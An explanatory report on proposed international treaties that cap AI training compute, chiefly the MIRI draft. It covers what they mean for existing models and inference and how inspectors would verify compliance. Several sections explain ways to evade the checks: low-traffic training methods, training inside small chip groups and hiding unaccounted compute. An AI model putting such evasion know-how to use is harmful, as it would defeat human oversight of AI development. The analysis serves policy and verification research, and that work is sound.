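# What a Treaty Capping AI Training Would Mean for Robotics, Consumer Apps and Running Existing Models

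## What a training-compute cap limits, and which treaties have been proposed

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Several groups of researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties around such a cap because they fear that AI companies will build systems nobody can control. They chose to limit training because the most capable models have so far come from the largest training runs, which need thousands of costly, specialised chips that governments can trace. No such treaty is in force, but the drafts' numbers and definitions are specific enough to work out how far companies could still develop robots, sell consumer apps and run existing models.

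### Training, inference and how to count them

A modern AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers called parameters and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the computation that sets the parameters. A program feeds the model text, images or other data, or lets it attempt tasks by trial and error, and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the results. Inference is running the trained model, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

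Training usually happens in stages. Pre-training comes first and normally takes the most computation. It gives a language model its general abilities, mainly by having it predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. Post-training covers all later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and write code. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

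Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros and 10^25 is ten times as much. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip, which some proposals also limit.

Two rules of thumb give the totals for language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or fragments of words):

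- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The factor of 2 arises because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token. Training needs that same forward calculation plus a backward one to work out how each parameter should change. The backward calculation takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, so the factor for training is 2 + 4 = 6.

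Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the training rule, that took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is consistent with the estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, which is just under 10^25. For inference, each token takes 2 × 70 billion, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, so a 500-token answer takes about 7 × 10^13. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, could in principle do that arithmetic in less than a tenth of a second.

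Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It was trained on close to 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training Llama 3 70B took as much arithmetic as generating 90 billion of those 500-token answers. A popular service can generate more than that, so inference also uses many chips. But a cap on training alone doesn't count inference, so a company could serve a model for ten years without getting any closer to the limit.

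### The limits in the MIRI draft

The most detailed text comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a full example treaty with commentary. Their aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define for treaty purposes as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They define a training run broadly, as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, whether by pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (the technical name for learning by trial and error). The draft has these limits:

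- Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, it bans training.
- Above 10^23 FLOP it bans post-training.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, a developer must report the run beforehand, with its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Any linked set of AI chips faster than 16 H100s, a "covered chip cluster", must sit in a declared and monitored facility.

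Below 10^22 FLOP anyone may train without asking.

Scher and colleagues propose limiting training compute because a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check it. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and tests can reveal a dangerous ability only after the model exists. Because nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence either, they cautiously set the ban slightly below the level of strong models of August 2025, citing DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. As precedent for a limit below what already exists, they point to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

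The gap also serves as a buffer against better algorithms, which let developers reach a given ability with less computation each year. The draft's commentary uses an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third annually. At that rate, each FLOP achieves about four times as much now as it did sixteen months ago, in August 2025. A run at exactly 10^24 FLOP would now achieve roughly what took 4 × 10^24 then, which is the team's figure for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model of early 2025. Part of the buffer has therefore already gone, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into better algorithms and lets the treaty's technical body change the thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

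The reasons for the lower limits are more practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at 8-bit precision and half of their theoretical speed, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist is unlikely to cross the monitoring threshold by accident, and an illegal run on an undeclared cluster just under the limit would be very slow. Models at the 10^22 scale have also seemed harmless so far.

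The reasoning is coherent, but it supports having a limit much more strongly than it supports setting that limit at 10^24. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses, and they kept the 10^24 and 10^22 limits in the version they presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI.

### Models that already exist

The MIRI draft does not outlaw a model solely because its original training exceeded the cap. According to its commentary, data centres would keep running existing services, including current versions of ChatGPT, under monitoring. Part of the reason is that no treaty could recall copies of models that people have already downloaded. By the MIRI team's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many of them had released the parameters for anyone to download.

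The draft classes any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, whatever its purpose or method, and so limits it to 10^23 FLOP. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 240 billion tokens by the training rule, which is ample for teaching a new specialism but small compared with the 15 trillion tokens used in the original pre-training. A model ten times the size could be trained on a tenth as many tokens. The owner would need the inspectors' approval to go above 10^22 FLOP, or 24 billion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model.

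The ban applies to "any post-training run", but the articles on definitions and training give no rule for adding successive runs together. A company could try to split one large upgrade into ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Each run would need approval, so inspectors could refuse, but they would have to rely on their own judgement rather than a clear prohibition. Negotiators would want to settle this, since AI companies normally improve their products through repeated updates.

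A compute cap does not have to exempt existing models, as an earlier draft shows. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21, but its treaty text prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit. Read literally, that would have required shutting down GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, and would now make it illegal to keep a copy of Llama 3 70B on a hard drive. Whether a treaty would affect the AI people use today therefore depends first on which activities it prohibits, and then on its compute threshold.

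### Four proposals compared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, surveyed eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found that four specify thresholds. Besides the MIRI draft, these are the following:

- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" built from chip controls, licences and export rules.
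- Miotti and colleagues (2025), in *A Narrow Path*, lay out a phased plan for avoiding extinction from AI.
- Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for closing off superintelligence while developing controllable "Tool AI".

The table takes its thresholds from the survey and sets them against the proposals' own wording.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Lighter control from | Form of the lighter control | Comparison with the proposal's wording |
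|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and inspection | Agrees |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed | 10^25 appears as an example of a ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny" |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence | Survey's figures |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Survey: licence | Cap agrees; the main provisions attach reporting to 10^25 |

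The survey's reading in the second row is firmer than what Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote. They argue for a pause above some threshold, but they mention 10^25 FLOP only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite. They say more about how an expert panel should revise a threshold, lowering it whenever a new model matches earlier performance with less computation. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the survey's reading may well reflect what the group had in mind.

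Aguirre's essay would require developers to calculate and report the computation behind models above 10^25 FLOP, but it bases its proposed licence tiers on a model's capability. *A Narrow Path* takes a similar approach to later modifications. The survey lists an "application licence" that depends on whether a change makes the model more capable, not on FLOP. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, describes such a licence in a policy brief, with automatic approval for applications that don't significantly upgrade the model.

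The proposals also differ in which operations they count. The MIRI draft uses the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations. Aguirre's cap covers all the computation that goes into a model's output, and the definitions in Keep the Future Human include data preparation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run. If a developer used one model to write training material for another, the computation used to write it would count too. These differences could move a borderline run across a limit, but they are far too small to explain the thousandfold gap between 10^24 and 10^27.

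### What each cap would catch today

As of mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Had the largest runs kept to that trend after Grok 4, they would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025. The leading companies seldom publish these figures, so it is quite possible that an undisclosed run has done so.

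Data centers already have enough hardware to reach the proposed caps. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, expected one site, Colossus 2, to more than double that number by the end of 2026. GPT-4's training run is usually estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so forty such runs a month would take 8 × 10^26 FLOP. A site of that size could reach Aguirre's cap in under six weeks and MIRI's in less than an hour.

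The next table shows whether a developer could repeat some well-known training runs from scratch after a cap took effect. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, come from the MIRI draft. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

| Training run | Approximate FLOP | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
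|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 2 × 10^20 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 times over | Allowed | Allowed |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 5 times over | Allowed | Allowed |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 × 10^24 | 6 times over | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 times over | 2 times over | Allowed |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 times over | 50 times over | Allowed, at half the cap |

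A cap of 10^27 would allow nearly all current activity, and every run in the table could be repeated. A newcomer could build a rival to Grok 4, and a robotics company could train a large general model without coming near the limit. The cap would stop the next jump in scale, which only a handful of companies can afford. Developers would still have reporting and licensing duties starting at 10^25, and both proposals also limit computing speed.

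A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop the training of new general-purpose models of a kind that mid-sized companies were giving away in 2024 and 2025. Renting the chips for a run of that size costs around a million dollars, so the cap would affect start-ups and well-funded university groups as well as the largest companies. The number of developers affected is hard to estimate. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds far below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

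The lower cap still leaves considerable room for development. Specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold fall below even the monitoring line. By the training rule, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a new 8-billion-parameter model on about 20 trillion tokens, though the training would need approval. Developers could also build on stronger models from before the agreement, within the 10^23 limit, or seek an exemption, which the MIRI draft allows for uses such as self-driving vehicles. Claims that "a training cap would not affect" some industry mean almost nothing unless the size of the cap is given. They are mostly true at 10^27 FLOP but need checking case by case at 10^24.

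### Where governments stand, and the "pacing" alternatives

As of December 2026, all of these texts are proposals by private groups. The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China, which would form its initial Executive Council and decide by consensus. Aguirre likewise treats agreement between the two as the minimum. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but that agreement does not limit anyone's training. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it.

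Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which models face extra rules, not to cap training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer that meets these duties may train a model of any size. California's SB 53, a transparency law for AI developers, uses 10^26 FLOP to define a "frontier model". MIRI's proposed ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Legislators who only recently accepted the higher thresholds would be hard to persuade.

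Leaders of AI companies have begun to call for "pacing", which is easy to confuse with a training cap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build its successor. The wait would limit how quickly one generation follows another, but not the size of a training run. Amodei opposes a general pause.

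*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) describes a plan that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested at the end of November. AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Unlike a FLOP cap, a perplexity limit would restrict an efficient model that reached a forbidden score with little computation, but would allow an enormous training run that was too inefficient to reach that score.

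Unlike most tests of ability, perplexity can be forecast fairly well from smaller experiments, provided developers keep the same methods and data. It is much less clear what a given score means for real tasks. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised that objection within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), arguing that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Neither pacing plan would set a training limit comparable to MIRI's 10^24 FLOP for a robot maker or app developer working well behind the frontier.

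## Running existing models: what is allowed and how it would be checked

The groups that want to cap training disagree about inference, or running existing models. The MIRI draft permits it under inspection. Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path* also limit how fast computers may run, and the AI Futures Project, a Californian forecasting group, would require AI companies to use most of their computing power for inference. All these plans need inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is running existing models for customers or training a new one. At present inspectors could do this only in part, so the MIRI draft could force a service to close even though its owner had broken no rule.

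### Permitted, limited or required

Scher and colleagues leave inference legal because they think the main danger comes from models nobody has trained yet. They argue that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference too, with much more invasive measures. They also considered destroying the world's AI chips, which would put a cheating state years away from a dangerous model. They decided the extra safety was not clearly worth losing the chips' benefits, as long as inspectors could track the chips and check their use.

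The permission to run existing models also gives countries a reason to join. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, and the commentary suggests they could go further and stop those countries from renting chips or using models over the internet.

The permission to keep running existing models rests partly on a judgement about the models of August 2025, which the drafters thought were not obviously able to do much towards creating a superintelligence. A treaty that took effect now would also let owners keep running the stronger models released since then, so negotiators would have to make that judgement again.

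Aguirre would restrict inference directly. In an example in *Keep the Future Human*, he pairs a training cap of 10^27 FLOP with a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for running AI. With only a training cap, the owners of a trained model could run it with as much computation as they could afford, which can improve its answers. The speed limit would restrict this, in keeping with Aguirre's aim of ruling out superintelligence by any route. Koopmanschap and Barten report that *A Narrow Path* includes identity checks on computing providers' customers and kill switches, in addition to its licences and speed limit.

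A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s equals the theoretical speed of about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Even at a tenth of that speed, those chips could run a 70-billion-parameter model and produce about 12 billion 500-token answers a day. That is ample for most services, but the largest sites are already bigger. Colossus 2 is expected to handle the equivalent of forty GPT-4-sized training runs a month, which would mean sustaining about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The effect of the limit would depend on what inspectors counted. If they added up all the chips at a site, the biggest sites could use only part of their capacity for inference. If they counted each copy of a model separately, the limit would hardly matter, because a chatbot service consists of many copies that each run on a small group of chips.

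*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, sets out rules that the American government could impose on its own AI companies without waiting for a treaty. During a pause, a company would have to use all its computing power for "external inference", which means running models for outside customers. In a milder version, it would use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else, including training and experiments. It would also have to publish the safety research and most of its code.

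The purpose is to slow AI research by denying it chips. Lifland and colleagues favour fixed shares because auditors can measure them and because a government would find it hard to manipulate them to hurt a company it disliked. They concede a large drawback, which is that a constant percentage gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. They would rather have that time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and the models could help more with safety.

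For chatbot users, this is the most favourable of the proposals, because during a pause the company could use its chips only to serve customers. Its own engineers could not even run an old model on them. Auditors would need a strict definition of a customer, or a company could sell its computing power to a subsidiary that continued the research. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the same distinction between computation that serves outside users and computation that a laboratory feeds back into training. A company that has a model write a million solutions to mathematics problems is doing inference, but it may plan to train its next model on them.

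A gentler version of the idea relies on incentives. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposed that if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government should encourage companies to move chips and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers and building applications.

### One data centre under the MIRI draft

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on 10,000 H100s in one building. The chips cost roughly $300 million at 2025 prices. The site is far above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so Article V of the MIRI draft applies to it.

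Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, the company's government would have to declare the site to the treaty's technical body and enter it in a register. The entry would give the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and describe how they are connected. The government would update it at least every 90 days. A site this large could stay where it is and remain privately owned. A firm with three eight-chip servers in an office would also be over the limit, and might have to move them into a bigger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider that burdensome, since many companies already rent computing power this way.

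Routine maintenance would also change. Any planned transfer of chips needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, although the draft presumes approval for transfers between members and lets operators report emergency moves afterwards. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have overseen its destruction. With 10,000 chips, the company would have frequent failures, so it would need to keep spares on site and do a lot of paperwork.

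Article VII then requires continuous checks on the chips. The technical body could choose among on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters for power, heat and network traffic, and devices on the chips, which might include a remote off switch. The company would have to declare its workloads. It might state, for example, that 8,000 of its chips ran a particular version of the chatbot on a given set of requests between noon and one o'clock. The technical body could then rerun some of those requests to check the declaration.

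The same article lets the technical body slow the chips or the links between them so that the chips remain useful for inference but not for training. A cap on the chips' arithmetic would slow a chatbot less than a training run, because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each new token it writes, and it often spends longer waiting for them than calculating. The company would notice the cap more when users submitted long documents, because reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic at once. A limit on memory speed, which the draft also allows, would slow the chatbot directly.

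### Telling training from inference by network traffic

Slowing the links between chips is the most developed of these ideas. A developer trains a large model by making many copies of it, spreading each copy over a group of chips, and giving each one different data. After every step, the copies exchange gradients, the calculated adjustments to the parameters, to stay identical. Copies that serve customers only take in prompts and send out answers, so they don't need to exchange anything with each other.

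Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters:

- Training: 671 billion gradients × 2 bytes each is about 1.3 terabytes, which every copy must send and receive at each step. With a step every 10 seconds, that is more than 250 gigabytes a second.
- Inference: 72 chips × 10,000 tokens a second × 2 bytes each is about 1.4 megabytes a second.

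Training therefore needs more than a hundred thousand times as much traffic as inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose supervisor was the MIRI draft's lead author, also tested the idea on two machines with two older Nvidia A100 chips each. Training two small language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text questions took about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes a second, and video needed less because each clip took so long to compute. A limit of 1 megabyte a second, slower than many home internet connections, separated all the inference from the training.

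That limit would be too tight for real services. The DeepSeek-R1 estimate already exceeds it. The image test produced only one picture every two seconds, and a group of chips making fifty a second would need about 70 megabytes a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend setting each limit to suit the service. This is sensible, but inspectors would have to know how busy each service is, and an operator who wanted room to cheat would exaggerate its traffic. Loading a model onto the chips also breaks the limit, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the model through a server that the inspectors trust, which would first confirm that the model was permitted.

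Developers have found ways to train with less traffic, partly so that they can combine distant data centres. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each copy of the model trains alone for perhaps hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin used DiLoCo with an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the run, because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. A hard limit on bandwidth would have done less to stop it, because at 1 megabyte a second, 100 gigabytes take 28 hours to send, while 10 terabytes take almost four months. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test newer methods that may need even less traffic.

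Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because most of it is ordinary inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer then uses the results in a comparatively small amount of conventional training. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only a small fraction of its weights, also produces little traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither method and accept that slow links may not stop them. This is a serious gap for the MIRI draft because both methods are common in post-training, where the draft sets its lowest limit, 10^23 FLOP.

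Slow links between groups of chips also don't prevent training inside a group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. At the speeds the MIRI draft assumes, 128 H100s would pass 10^23 FLOP in nine days and 10^24 in three months without sending any gradients outside the group. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, describes a design that makes each "inference pod" just big enough to serve a model of a fixed maximum size. But the company is trying to detect the covert training of models larger than today's frontier. Slow links would enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP much better than one of 10^24.

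### Checking the records

For smaller runs, inspectors would have to look at the work the chips are doing. Under what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", the operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors test the register, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for an illegal run. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, the chatbot company's 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, or 0.3% of a year. To rule out a single run of that size by compute accounting alone, the company would have to account for 99.7% of its chip time for the year.

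Inspectors could check the company's records without repeating all that work. They could have the company hand over the records in a form it could not alter later, then pick some at random to run again. If one record in 300 were false, an inspector who re-ran 1,000 of them would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The same model can produce slightly different numbers from the same prompt on different chips, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and a clever cheat would try to stay within that tolerance.

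*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment for doing this. Network taps copy the traffic on a data centre's cables, and a computer with no outside connection evaluates a random sample of it. The system could also confirm that a site ran only approved models, which a traffic limit cannot do.

Sampling fails if the operator leaves work out of its records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to address this by fingerprinting everything that crosses a data centre's connection to the outside world. The method does not depend on a processor that both sides trust, so it could be used even if neither government would accept the other's hardware. Inspectors would still need separate methods to decide whether the declared work complied with the treaty.

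How accurate the checks need to be depends heavily on the cap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three standards and says at least one must be met before one can be confident that inference checks would slow training substantially. One standard is proof that accounts for more than 95% of a site's computation. The paper reports no known prototype that meets any of the three, though a later note adds that the task looks feasible. If the chatbot company could hide the remaining 5%, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days, unless slow links held it back, but repeating Grok 4's training would take it 32 years. Checks of that quality would be useful under Aguirre's cap but would miss a good deal of prohibited training under MIRI's.

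### When the chips must be switched off

Article VII of the MIRI draft covers the case where none of these methods is good enough. If the technical body finds that it cannot get sufficient assurance about how some chips are being used, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Because this depends on the quality of the available methods and not on the operator's conduct, the chatbot company could keep perfect records and still lose its service. The clause sets no notice period and makes no exception for chips that a hospital or an emergency service depends on.

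The United States or China could use its veto to block a shutdown on its own territory. But the veto also covers the choice of verification methods, so in a dispute one government could reject the method that was keeping the other's data centres open.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the power switch makes the system dependable. Once all the chips are in known buildings, someone can always cut the electricity, whatever else has failed. This is a convincing account of enforcement, but they deliberately leave out commercial and legal difficulties. A business that has built its customer service or accounting around a model faces a new risk if an international body can reliably shut that model off, and a prudent business would keep a fallback.

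The size of that risk depends on how soon the methods are ready. In the brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the United Nations' scientific advisers were fairly optimistic, counting the amount of computing power and its allocation among the things inspectors could verify already or in the near future. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious in late 2024. They thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, although physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Naci Cankaya calls for demonstrations and pilots, starting with one in which engineers refit a cluster to do only inference.

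| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Nuclear inspectors already use them | They show which chips are present, but little about what the chips compute |
| Software that measures traffic | Sarbakysh and Moskvin: prototype on four chips, deployable in a couple of person-weeks | The operator runs the software and can fake the readings |
| Physically slower links | Scher and Thiergart: minor changes to existing technology | Training inside a group of chips goes unnoticed |
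| Network taps with re-running | Cankaya: open questions about splitting optical signals and manufacturing at scale | Re-running needs computers that both sides trust |
| Tamper-resistant devices on chips | Scher and colleagues: two to five years for good versions | Operators must replace or refit existing chips |

The most detailed plan for a pause depends on equipment that engineers have not yet built. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China declare their computing power, pause the training of new models and refit their data centres to do only inference. Training later resumes under joint rules, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blogger's guide to the scenario, each side's auditors could enter the other's licensed sites, and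 the technology is one to two years from ready. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is asking hardware engineers to build and test the refitting kits, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

Lifland and colleagues write that if governments agreed on a pause before anyone had prepared, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. They think the United States could pause its own companies almost immediately, because auditors with access to an American firm have an easier task than inspectors facing a rival state. So a treaty signed in the next few months would probably force governments to choose between weak checks and widespread shutdowns, at least for the first year or two. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version of their agreement that would give engineers some of that time before the strict rules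 applied.

### Costs, privacy and trade secrets

Monitoring software would cost an operator very little. Rebuilding the network and losing flexibility would cost more. Companies can now use the same chips to serve customers during the day and train models at night, but they could not do that at a site divided into small groups of chips with slow links between them. They might also struggle to serve a new model too big for one group.

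Under the MIRI draft, Executive Council members would fund the technical body's regular budget, but Articles V and VII provide no compensation for operators. The commentary mentions only that the American government would have to pay for any property it took to centralise chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but think the risk of extinction justifies them.

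One answer to complaints about intrusion is that permanent inspection has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is present. These examples show that businesses can operate under permanent inspection, but in both cases the inspectors work for the business's own government. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a closer parallel because governments that distrust one another accept its findings. It operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites around the world, but these monitor uranium, whereas monitoring the use of AI models could expose private conversations.

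The method determines what inspectors would learn about those conversations. A traffic meter records how much data moves and when, and the operator can encrypt all the data. Re-running reveals more, because the inspector needs the original prompt and the answer. Even a sample of a thousand records out of billions would include some medical or legal questions that users had asked in confidence. Scher and colleagues reply that the methods should be secure and give inspectors only the information they need. The isolated computers in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* are one attempt to achieve this. Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The paper treats this as a fallback for when the technique matures.

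All these methods check whether chips are doing inference. If a treaty also restricts AI research, as the MIRI draft does, governments would have a reason to check what the inference is used for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes one option, which is to run automatic classifiers over every prompt, tool use and output to detect forbidden research. Because a research project can run its models on relatively few chips, this would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. AI companies already use similar technology to scan conversations for dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons, but a user who dislikes one company's scans can choose another provider. Near-universal scanning under a treaty would remove that choice, which is the most serious privacy objection to any of these schemes.

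Re-running a declared workload could expose trade secrets, because the inspector's computer needs the model's parameters, which are often the most valuable thing an AI company owns. Scher and Thiergart would do the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. This provision is meant mainly for armies and intelligence agencies, and the draft acknowledges that unequal treatment could look unfair and weaken support for the agreement.

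Lifland and colleagues worry less about leaks in an international deal, because *AI 2040* would have the participants publish all their AI research. Companies would then have few algorithmic secrets for an inspector to steal. But companies would still keep the parameters of their most advanced models private, and a re-run requires those parameters.

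## When running a model can substitute for training one

Even with perfect inspections, developers would still have a legal way to improve their systems under a training cap. A company barred from training a bigger model can use more computation on each answer from the model it already has. The parameters stay the same, so the MIRI draft does not treat the extra computation as training. Whether this undermines the cap depends on how much training the extra inference can replace and on what the strongest existing models can do without further training.

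### How extra inference improves an answer

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can do more calculation on a hard question only by processing more tokens. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in late 2024, write at length before they answer, which lets them split a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cites gains on some science and mathematics tests that would otherwise have taken ten times as much training. Part of that gain comes from further training that teaches a model to reason this way, so the owner of an older model could not get all of it just by letting the model write for longer.

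Another method is to make many attempts and keep the best one. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

- 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of producing at least one right answer in ten attempts, and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. The user still has to recognise the right answer, which automatic tests can do for a computer program but not for a business plan.

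The formula also shows why the gains run out. Suppose each attempt by a model has a 5% chance of success on half the problems in a test and no chance on the other half. Putting the average success rate of 2.5% into the formula predicts that the model will solve 92% of the problems within a hundred attempts. It will actually solve about 50%, because no number of attempts will solve the other half. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by modelling how the success rate varies from problem to problem.

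A second model can do the selecting when no automatic test exists. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) describes a system that decides how far to pursue each line of reasoning and has another model score the steps. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the system raised the share of correct answers on 500 competition mathematics problems from 43.8% to 65.4% without changing Llama's parameters.

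Agents use extra inference in a third way. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, and the program carries it out and returns the result before the model chooses again. This gives the model facts and exact calculations that its parameters do not contain. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that an agent's ability depends as much on the surrounding software as on the model. The MIRI draft mostly does not restrict that software, because its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that do not change the parameters.

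### The exchange rate with training

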